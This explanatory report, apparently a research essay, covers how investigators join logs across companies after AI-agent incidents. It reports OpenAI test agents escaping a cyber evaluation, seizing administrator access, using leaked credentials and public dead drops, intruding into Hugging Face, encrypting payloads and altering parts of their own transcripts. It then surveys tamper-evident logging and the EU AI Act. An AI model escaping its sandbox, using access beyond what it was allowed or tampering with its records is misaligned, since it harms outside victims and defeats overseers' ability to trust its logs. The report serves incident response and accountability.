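| 11–13 | The test continues, and nobody notices the attack | Agents enter the production systems, and their activity ends on the 13th |
| 16 | | The company discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 | An alert leads staff to unexpected activity on OpenAI's own systems | |
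| 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials and report them | The company replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part | |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model powered them. OpenAI inquired the next day as a possible victim, so its inquiry did not identify the model.

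OpenAI already had some warning signs in its own records. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory and took it offline. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later on a rebuilt server. It concedes some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

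Even the alert on 19 July did not point to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found the connection, based on a talk the company gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. That request might have revealed the connection even if Hugging Face had never published its disclosure.

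### Credentials, a hostname and a shared account

OpenAI's responders found the credentials in files from an account that the agents had used to store data and tools. The account was at a storage provider that OpenAI calls Organization 1. When Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of the credentials during its own response, OpenAI thought both companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported two more matches. Its investigators had come across the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

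Some of these join keys are stronger evidence than others. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where another attacker could have found them. If the two replaced credentials were among those 14, the match could have been a coincidence. The login for the Organization 1 account had also leaked, in a public archive of pasted text. The hostname match is less likely to be a coincidence, because the hostname belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research systems.

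An investigator can combine such matches with Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂

Here each L is the probability of a match if the two incidents are the same, divided by its probability if they are unrelated. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% chance that they are the same, or odds of 1 to 9. If L is 20 for the credential match, the chance rises to about 69%. If L is 50 for the hostname match, the chance then rises to about 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a second match can make an uncertain link nearly certain.

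The formula works only if the matches are independent under either explanation. The Organization 1 account adds less evidence than it seems to, because OpenAI found the credentials inside it, and anyone who had broken into that account could also have taken the credentials.

The match also depended on good record-keeping. OpenAI preserved the files in the account when it removed them from public view, and Hugging Face knew which credentials it had replaced. If OpenAI had deleted the files to contain the attack, it might have lost the evidence that identified the victim.

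### What each company could see

Three other companies were involved. One was Modal, which rents out computing power. One of its customers had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes, and the agents used it as a base. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform (quoted in Willison, 2026).

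The table combines what the companies have reported with what services like theirs would normally record.

| Company | Its records could show | They would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' actions, reasoning and messages, and alerts from its own network | Hugging Face's view of the intrusion and its response |
| Hugging Face | Activity on its servers, the credentials that the agents took, and agent logs recovered from the Modal customer's sandbox | Who ran the agents, which model they used, and their reasoning |
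| Modal | A customer's sandbox running code and sending traffic | The purpose of the code, or any sign that the customer had not approved it |
| Organization 1 | Files uploaded to a user's account with a valid login | That the login had leaked and that AI agents were using it |
| JFrog | OpenAI's reports of flaws in Artifactory | The agents' activity, since OpenAI hosted the software itself |

JFrog's records would help explain how the agents escaped, but not where they went. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a new version of JFrog's Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

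The list of companies is probably incomplete. According to *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI reported that the agents had accessed four accounts at four outside services. The agents used one account as a relay and one for storage, and these seem to be the Modal customer's account and the one at Organization 1. They only read from the other two, so two more services may hold records of the agents' access.

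### The 17,600 recovered actions

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's systems. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox at Modal. They matched the log entries to shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) and to answers submitted for evaluation, then compared the entries with logs from Hugging Face's own platform. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads, but Hugging Face deciphered most of these using open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run.

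Timestamps alone would have been a poor way to match these records. The actions came every 22 seconds on average over about 108 hours. If the two systems' clocks could differ by up to 5 seconds either way, the formula for matching D's payment requests by time gives about a 63% chance (e^(−10/22)) that no other action fell within the ten-second window, and a lower chance in busy periods. A distinctive command that appears in both logs would usually identify an action much better than its timestamp.

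Hugging Face was lucky to find the sandbox logs, since the agents could have deleted them or used a base it could not reach. It had to separate genuine damage from decoy activity in the logs. It first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Its staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own servers and say they did in hours what would usually take days.

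Hugging Face could see many actions but could only infer the agents' aim from them, and it believed they had tried to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They also counted about 700 agents in the attack, whereas Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent". The agents shared credentials and a base, so an outside observer would have struggled to tell them apart.

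### Gaps in OpenAI's records

Two of these investigators work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Under an agreement with OpenAI, they examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, chance could move this estimate by about 6 percentage points in either direction.

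Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, partly because OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's container (the isolated environment it ran in), which erased the most recent entries. An unknown share of transcripts also end early. Some agents exchanged files through outside services, and the copy of the message board does not cover those exchanges.

That copy may also have gaps, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator permissions on the cluster that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably did not delete or change many messages, but they cannot rule it out. They also found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors received.

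The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI considered it infeasible to retrieve all the action times in the time available, so the investigators reconstructed them. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions, and they warn that small errors may remain. Such errors matter little for a chart of activity per hour but more for matching a transcript to Hugging Face's logs, since an error of one minute would span about three of the recovered actions.

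Another weakness was that there was so much text that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have caught a lie.

### What the agents left in public

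SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security vendor, shows how much an outsider could learn without either company's logs. The vendor's monitoring had found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools, command output and stolen files. The vendor listed 544 objects and retrieved 510 (94%).

The upload times span 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign. Only some of the agents' activity in those hours passed through the two repositories, so the high retrieval rate is weak evidence of how much of the attack the vendor saw. But within that period, the vendor could reconstruct part of the operation down to individual commands. A vendor has a commercial reason to stress the value of its monitoring, but the files could help others check the two companies' accounts.

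### The Medicare portal and other slow notifications

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own, so it could answer OpenAI's request on the day it arrived. A victim that has not noticed an intrusion depends on the agents' operator to contact it, which can take much longer.

In September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that OpenAI agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the agents accessed both public and non-public files, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, which runs the portal. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's call came nine days after the agents first entered the production systems.

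After such a delay, the victim may have already deleted its logs. A website that kept its access logs for 90 days would have had 6 days left to save the relevant entries, and one that kept them for 30 days would have already deleted them. OpenAI's records could still show what its agents requested, but the second website could not check those records independently.

Earlier events at Hugging Face show the kind of record an agent's operator can supply for matching. On 26 May, OpenAI agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and a small relay program on the site. Their requests went through WebCache, OpenAI's service for controlled internet access, which logged them, so OpenAI can date the request to create a private dataset to 20:15 UTC. If Hugging Face still has its logs from May, it could search them for that minute and that credential. OpenAI has found no evidence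 connecting these events to the July intrusion.

In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI statement saying the company has notified "dozens of third parties" and is publishing anonymized summaries of what its agents did. Anonymizing the summaries protects the victims, but it also removes the names, addresses and account details that other organizations could match against their own records. A company that has not heard from OpenAI would find it hard to tell from a summary whether its own strange log entries came from the same agents.

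The number of cases makes individual notification slow. According to an Axios report summarized by Tom's Hardware, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many were failed attempts, and some happened in tests that resembled deliberate efforts to provoke bad behaviour, so most may have no outside victim. But checking 20,000 incidents for even one hour each would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

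### What a shared identifier would have changed

If every request from OpenAI's test had carried an identifier naming OpenAI and the agent responsible, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI on 11 July, while the attack was still under way, and OpenAI could have stopped the test. Hugging Face could also have told the 700 agents apart in its logs. Modal and Organization 1 could have searched for the same identifier and found their parts of the record without waiting for someone to call them.

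But OpenAI had little reason to set up such an identifier for outside services, because it did not intend the agents to reach them. Like the agents on DseWiki, these agents had little reason to identify themselves. They were already using other people's credentials, so they could have copied someone else's identifier too.

Even an identifier added by OpenAI's network would probably have been lost before it reached Hugging Face, because the agents often sent requests through other companies' services. One such service takes screenshots of web pages and makes a new request for each page.

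The join keys that did work remained in the records because the agents had to use them. The agents needed a credential to enter a protected system and an account to share files through Organization 1, but they could do both without a trace ID.

A company could use this to plant a join key. It could ask a service such as Hugging Face to issue a decoy credential that grants no access but alerts both companies when someone tries it, then leave the credential where an escaped agent might look. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems but does not specify what kind. Such a decoy would have linked the two investigations as soon as an agent tried it, though the agents might have found working credentials first.

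## Logs that reveal tampering

Comparing two companies' records proves little if either company could have rewritten its own. After the wrong payment, B could change the wording of A's message in its database and leave no sign of the edit. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such a change, though it cannot prevent it.

### From a hash to a chain

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, which all the designs below use, produces 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the text gives a value that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value.

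In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose B's log has eight entries and B edits entry 3. The hash of entry 3 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 4. B could correct the copy, but that changes the hash of entry 4, so B would have to rewrite every later entry too. The hash of entry 8 would then change, and anyone who had saved the original hash would notice.

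If nobody outside B has saved a hash from the chain, B can rewrite the whole chain undetected. The newest entry is also vulnerable, because no later entry contains its hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test in which entries were edited and deleted at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Checking the chain detected the changes at nine positions but not at the last.

A chain is also slow to check. Verifying entry 3 against a hash saved a billion entries later requires recomputing every hash in between.

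### A Merkle tree over eight entries

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one hash remains. That last hash is the root.

```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
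```

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, uses the hashing rules of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates:

h6 = H(0x00 ‖ entry 6)

h56 = H(0x01 ‖ h5 ‖ h6)

H is SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The different first bytes keep anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry.

Suppose entry 6 records B's order to C, and an auditor already has the root. B gives the auditor entry 6 and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor then does the following:

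1. Hash entry 6 to get h6.
2. Combine h5 and h6 to get h56.
3. Combine h56 and h78 to get h5678.
4. Combine h1234 and h5678, and compare the result with the root.

If they match, entry 6 is in the log. B has not had to show the other seven entries.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root combined h1234 and h56. The log now has eight entries, and B supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor combines the first two and checks the result against the old root. The auditor then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, combines h1234 with that, and checks the result against the new root. If both checks succeed, B has only added entries, because it could not find hashes that pass both checks if it had altered one of the first six.

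Doubling the size of a log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof, so a proof for a log of n entries contains at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 960 bytes |

Consistency proofs also grow with the logarithm of the log's size.

### Different histories for different readers

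These proofs do not help against a split view, in which B keeps two logs and shows them to different parties. Suppose B's agent asks C for the customer's old supplier in one log and the new supplier in the other. B could show A the first log and blame C for the mistake, then show C the second, which matches what C received. Each log has its own root and valid proofs.

The defence starts with a signed tree head, in which the log's operator signs the log's size, its root and the time. If A and C hold signed heads with the same size but different roots, they can prove that B kept two histories. If the sizes differ, they can ask for a consistency proof, which B cannot give.

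A and C can find this out only by comparing their tree heads, and they may never communicate. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports that the designers of Certificate Transparency saw this danger and wanted readers to exchange tree heads, but left the method to future work.

Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that adds its own signature to a tree head after checking that the head is consistent with the last one it signed. Readers accept only heads with enough of these signatures. If there are N witnesses and readers require k signatures, two conflicting heads can both pass only if the number of witnesses that signed both is at least

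2k − N

With ten witnesses and a requirement of seven signatures, at least four witnesses would have to break the rules.

The operator can also publish each root where everyone sees the same copy, as *Agent Flight Recorder* does on a public blockchain. In its tests, comparing histories with the published roots detected all ten split histories, while the hash chain and Merkle tree alone detected none. At the fees the designers assumed, publishing a root for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. But at one event per second, an intruder who took over B's computer could still rewrite up to 100 seconds of unpublished history.

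### Certificate Transparency and the reason to log

A certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's sites, and Google had no public list to check for them. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs, whose operators return a signed promise to add each one within a set time. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates it never requested.

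Authorities take part because their customers need certificates that work, and Chrome and Safari have rejected new public certificates without these promises since 2018. According to Zhang, the logs now cover billions of certificates. Zhang also points out that a log records an authority's claim to have issued a certificate without checking that the certificate's contents are correct. The website's owner has to check the contents.

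A few browsers reach nearly all web users, so they could impose a rule that no certificate authority could avoid. Agents' logs have no equivalent of the browser. D could refuse any payment request that arrived without proof that B had logged the order, but B and C might then switch to a less demanding payment company. A card network or a group of large banks might have power over payments similar to that of browsers over certificates.

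Certificates are public anyway, but A and B would not want competitors to read their orders, so they need a way to commit to a message without publishing it.

### A countersigned receipt between A and B

A countersigned receipt is a short statement about a message that both the sender and the receiver sign. For the order that A sends to B, it could work like this:

1. A chooses a random 16-byte value r and computes h = SHA-256(r ‖ m), where m is the message.
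2. A puts h in a receipt, signs the receipt, and sends it to B with m and r.
3. B computes h from the message it received. If the values match, B signs the receipt and returns it.
4. Both companies store the receipt, the message and r.

```
message:  sha256:41be…07da
from:     company-a.example/assistant
to:       company-b.example/purchasing-agent
trace:    7c1e…5c28
sent:     2026-10-07T09:57:40Z
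signed:   company A, company B
```

The random value r is there because a hash does not hide contents that someone could guess, as Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*. If an order could name any of 50,000 parts and 200 suppliers, a competitor could hash all 10 million combinations on a laptop and look for a match. With r included, the competitor would have to guess r as well.

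Suppose A's message said "same supplier as last time", and B later produces a version without those words. A can show the original message and r to an investigator, who computes h and finds B's signature on it. B cannot produce a different message with the same hash. Neither company has to show the message to anyone until there is a dispute. But the receipt reveals that A buys from B, so the companies might put only a hash of the whole receipt in a public log.

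B could read the order and then refuse to sign. A could guard against this by not treating the order as placed until the receipt arrives. B's signature also proves only that B received these words, whereas a delegation token can show what the customer authorized.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a related system called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's call signs the receipt. When B calls C, C signs hashes of the request and its answer. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log that witnesses check. A receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. These times exclude the network because the test used a simulated log.

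As with any signed receipt, a thief who stole C's key could sign false receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore uses the time when the log accepted a receipt, which C cannot choose. Receipts logged before C's key was revoked stay valid, and owners reject later ones. False receipts logged before C discovers the theft and revokes the key would still be treated as valid.

### Four agent logs from 2026

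Several developers have built these methods into logs for AI agents. The table gives results from four of them. The developers ran their own tests on different machines and tasks, so the speeds do not show which log is fastest.

| System | What it records | Cost | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PunkGo, by Zhang | Actions that agents submit on a user's own computer | 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action | Detected an edit to a stored event |
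| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Each tool call, with its approval, its effects and who delegated it | 0.05 ms and 512 bytes per event | Detected all edits, deletions, reorderings and split histories |
| NovaFabric, by Seyedkazemi Ardebili | A whole agent run, sealed with a signature and a trusted timestamp | 76 KB per run | Detected all three types tried |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2, by Beshane | Decisions by a program that checks requests against a policy | 0.14 ms, or 16 ms if saved to disk first | Software tests, with no detection rate |

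PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. It slows down as the log grows because it loads every stored hash before building a proof, which Merkle trees don't require. At 10,000 entries, a proof took 19 milliseconds, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical.

PunkGo keeps no record of actions it refuses, which is a more serious design choice for investigators. In one test, agents submitted 20 actions, five of which they had no permission to take, and the log held only the other 15. If B's agent had tried several forbidden suppliers before finding one it could use, the log would show only the last attempt.

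The tests of *Agent Flight Recorder* also show the value of recording events in labelled fields. A text search of an ordinary log for one safety check returned 79 matches, of which only one was correct. A search of the labelled fields returned only the correct one. However, the failures in the tests were artificial. The only real agent activity was 38 events from coding tasks, which the designers used to measure speed.

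Beshane studies what happens if a computer crashes just after an action. Suppose C tells B that the order succeeded before saving the log entry. If C's computer crashes in between, D has paid, but C has no record of why. C can avoid this gap only by saving the entry before it replies. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 can work either way, and its signed receipt shows whether the record had reached the disk.

Saving first reduced the system's capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240, which is still more than 20 million a day. The extra 16 milliseconds is probably worth it for payments, but it may not be for every page an agent reads.

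### SCITT and the competing formats

A log is more useful to other companies if they can check its proofs with their own software. The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) is writing standards for this. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943; Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is its main document, published by the IETF as a Proposed Standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement, such as a claim about a software package, and registers it with a log service. The service returns a receipt that others can check.

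In August, a companion document on how programs should communicate with such services was with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication, according to the group's document list, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. The IETF had also received a request to publish a profile for one type of receipt.

The architecture covers statements with a single issuer. A and B could still use it for their order if each registered its own statement about the same hash, or if B registered a statement that included A's signature.

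SCITT's standards are not specific to agents, and in May 2026 Figuera found no working-group draft that applied them to agents' tool calls. The group's page lists a related draft on receipts for agent sessions, but anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and many never become standards. *Agent Flight Recorder* discusses another draft, which defines an agent audit format with a hash chain and optional signatures, but no Merkle trees and no way to publish roots.

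These formats also differ in who signs. According to Figuera, in a draft by Tom Farley, a proxy between the agent and the tool server signs each access decision, while in one by Joseph Michalak, a gateway controlled by the agent's operator does. If B used Michalak's format, B would sign the record of its own conduct. Signet, an existing tool, comes closer to a countersigned receipt because it lets an MCP server sign its response with its own key.

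### Missing entries and false entries

The main objection to all these logs is that they show only whether an entry has changed since it was recorded. B could leave its agent's visit to the public page out of the log, or falsely record that the customer had approved the new supplier, and every hash and signature would still be correct. If OpenAI had sealed its transcripts after its agents altered some of them, the seal would have protected the altered versions.

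The designers mostly concede this. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal. Zhang writes that PunkGo records what agents claim to have done, which may differ from what they did. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record that no later check would detect.

The objection limits the value of the logs but does not remove it. With an ordinary database, B can wait until the customer complains, find out what the other companies know, and then edit its records to fit. Publishing the log's roots forces B to lie at the time of the order, before it knows whether there will be a dispute or which records the others will produce, so the lie is harder to get right. It does not make honest software mistakes any less likely.

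### Recording outside the agent's control

One response is to have a gateway or an operating system monitor, rather than the agent, record each call as it passes. An agent that has been misled then cannot leave calls out of the log.

Such a recorder can still produce incomplete logs, as NovaFabric's evaluation shows. NovaFabric captures model calls, tool calls and web requests without changes to the agent's code. For each of ten test scenarios, Seyedkazemi Ardebili listed the types of record a complete account should contain. On average, the sealed runs contained about 65% of those types. NovaFabric cannot yet capture some types, such as commands run outside the agent's process, so this does not mean that 35% of events were lost. By its own count, it recorded all 130 model calls and all 430 tool calls that it should have.

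An earlier version of the logger did worse, losing every network call, file change and human approval in every run without reporting an error. A signature on the records of one of those runs would still have been valid. The evaluation found the fault only because it compared the records with a list of expected events, which suggests that companies should test their loggers with known events before relying on them.

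In a separate test, a NovaFabric server confirmed 41,774 uploads but recorded nothing about them in its database, because the database had no tables. The uploaded files survived, but an operator who relied on the confirmations would have believed the database was recording the uploads.

Moving the recorder also leaves B in charge of it. A gateway protects B's records from B's agent, but not from B.

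### Receipts from the other side

Receipts from counterparties deal with that weakness. If C signs a receipt for every order, B cannot hide an order by deleting it from its log, because C's receipt would have no match there. B would need C's help, and C may have no reason to give it.

This works only for events that involve another company willing to sign. B's agent gets no receipt when it chooses one supplier over another or reads a note in its own memory. The site that hosts the public page could sign a receipt for each visit, but it gains nothing by doing so. Figuera calls this lack of incentive Sello's most fundamental limitation and puts its adoption in 2026 at zero.

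Even with wide adoption, an owner may not receive every receipt. A log operator could return ten of an agent's twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the operator returned every receipt that matches a search. Owners could download the whole log and search it themselves, or ask services to send each receipt to several logs. Both take more resources, and neither helps if B and C agree to sign a false account.

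### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying exactly which program it is. This is called remote attestation. B could run its gateway this way and publish the gateway's code. A could then check that B was using the published version and not one that skips certain suppliers.

*Agent Flight Recorder* and Zhang both propose this as future work, so neither has measured how well it works. An attacker might extract the attestation key, and the signed statements could then no longer be trusted. Even a genuine statement would not show that the agent gave the gateway accurate information.

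It also would not show that every action passed through the gateway. OpenAI's test agents, for example, reached the internet through a package store. An attested gateway at B would accurately record everything B's agent sent through it, but would miss anything the agent sent by another route.

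## Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Companies have little reason to keep records for outsiders, so voluntary logs and receipts may stay rare. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires automatic logs for some AI systems. But each log covers a single system, and the Act does not require two companies to keep logs that an investigator could match to each other.

### High-risk systems

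The logging duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses fall under biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an alert from the law firm White & Case. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, which EU law already regulates.

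Reordering a machine part is on neither list, so the Act does not require any of the five companies in the running example to log anything. Other laws may require records. Rules against money laundering, for instance, make payment firms such as D keep transaction records for years.

B's agent in the example would come under the Act if the customer ran a drinking-water plant and B sold the agent as a safeguard that spots failing disinfection pumps and orders parts before the water becomes unsafe. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. An agent that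 only saved the plant's staff time would not qualify, unless its failure would endanger people.

B's agent would probably count as high-risk on these facts. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The final version could change which systems qualify.

### What the log must contain

Article 12, which the European Commission's page *Article 12* gives in full, requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

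- finding situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses it under its own authority, apart from private use. B built its agent and runs it, so B is the provider and probably also the deployer.

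appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, so the provider must decide. B would almost certainly log its agent's choice of supplier, since a wrong part could leave a pump broken. It would log the public page that E's agent edited only if it considered web pages relevant to the risk. The guide recommends a unique run ID, but its purpose is to help reconstruct how a single company built its model.

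Only remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, has a detailed minimum. The log must contain:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

This minimum comes closer to what an investigator needs than anything else in the Article. If a police force used another agency's database, an investigator could tell from the log whose records to request next. But the Act does not specify how accurate the clock must be or require an identifier that the other agency would also record.

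### Keeping the log for six months

Article 19 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs those systems generate. Article 26(6), as given on the European Commission's page *Article 26*, requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

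A six-month log retention period is longer than the 84 days OpenAI took to notify the operator of Australia's Medicare portal. It would also cover a customer who reports a wrong payment after six weeks. It might be too short if a part fails a year after delivery, and B would then have to judge that its agent's purpose calls for a longer period.

Both rules apply only to logs under the company's control. If B rents a language model from another company, that company's servers may hold a copy of every prompt, but B does not control the copy, and neither rule requires B to obtain it. The same limit excludes the logs of C and D. If the water plant were the deployer but B ran the agent on B's own servers, the plant might not control any logs.

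A national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks whether products comply with EU law, can request these logs. Article 21 requires providers to grant access on a reasoned request, again as far as they control the logs. Deployers must also cooperate with the authority. For some systems that run on their maker's own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office replaces the national authority and can order a company to retain data. The Omnibus excludes critical infrastructure from this arrangement, so B would deal with its national authority. The Act gives A no right to see B's log.

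### One step down the supply chain

Article 25 comes closer than any other part of the Act to joining companies' records. The provider of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Under the Omnibus, breaches of this rule can now lead to a fine. For large companies, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two.

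C seems to be such a supplier because it provides the tool server, so B and C would need an agreement. B could argue that it cannot trace risks, as Article 12 requires, unless C logs B's trace ID and shares the matching entries when something goes wrong. C could reply that B can comply by logging its own calls. The Act does not list logs among the things to agree on, so the outcome would depend on what counts as "necessary" and on which company has more bargaining power.

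The duty ends at C because C's server is not a high-risk system, so the Act requires no agreement between C and its supplier, D. The Act also exempts third parties from the duty if they release their tools publicly under a free and open-source licence, unless those tools are general-purpose models. Many tool servers might qualify for this exemption.

Agents create a further difficulty because they may choose their tools while they work. If B's agent found C's server in a public directory and called it a second later, B and C would have no time to sign an agreement first. B could restrict its agent to servers whose operators have already signed one, but that would make the agent less useful.

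Article 25 also covers a change of provider. If B took a general office agent from another vendor and sold it as a safeguard for water plants, B would become the provider. Unless the original vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would have to give B technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. These would help B understand the agent, but they don't include a record of what it did for a particular customer.

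### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in Annex III, but the Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them.

| Systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use (Annex III), such as B's agent at the water plant | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
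| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | When their design changes significantly |

Older systems are those already on the market or in service when the duties begin. If B launches its agent in November 2027, B can keep running it without the required log as long as the design stays essentially the same. If one unit is on the market before the duties begin, later units of the same type and model are also exempt.

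That exemption suits a machine whose design stays fixed for a decade, but B's agent may get a new language model every few months. B and its regulator could easily disagree about whether a new model is a significant change of design.

The Act's rules for regulated products may also become narrower. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where a product's own safety law protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act, possibly including Articles 12, 19 and 25. AI safety components in machinery are already handled separately, and the Commission must add equivalents of the Act's requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

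### Unfinished standards

Technical standards could supply the details that Article 12 omits. The international candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, which became a draft international standard in 2025. It covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and an information model that defines what a log entry contains. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took it up as a European draft and were separately working on prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

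An information model would be a natural place for a trace ID, a stated clock accuracy and the name of the other party. Companies would not be directly bound by a European standard that included these, but those that followed it could presume that they met the matching requirements of the Act once the Commission had cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Most companies would probably rather follow such a standard than design their own log and defend it to a regulator.

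The European Union gave late standards as one reason for postponing the duties. After the Omnibus took effect, White & Case still described many of the standards and guidelines as under development. The delay leaves time to include fields in the standards for joining logs from different systems. The Omnibus also widened the scope of the guidelines the Commission must write, which now cover Articles 8 to 15 and 25 and the deployer's duties in Article 26. The Commission could recommend the same fields in those guidelines.

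### The joinability test

A log can satisfy the Act and still be useless for joining with other companies' logs. For each company in the water-plant version, the table shows whether the Act requires a log, whether that log must contain anything that would also appear in another company's log, who controls the log, and who can demand it.

| Company | Must it log? | Common identifier? | Common clock? | Other party's identity? | Who controls the log? | Who may demand it under the Act? |
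|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (assistant) | Only if A counts as a deployer of B's agent | No | No | No | A, for its own messages | The national authority, if A is a deployer |
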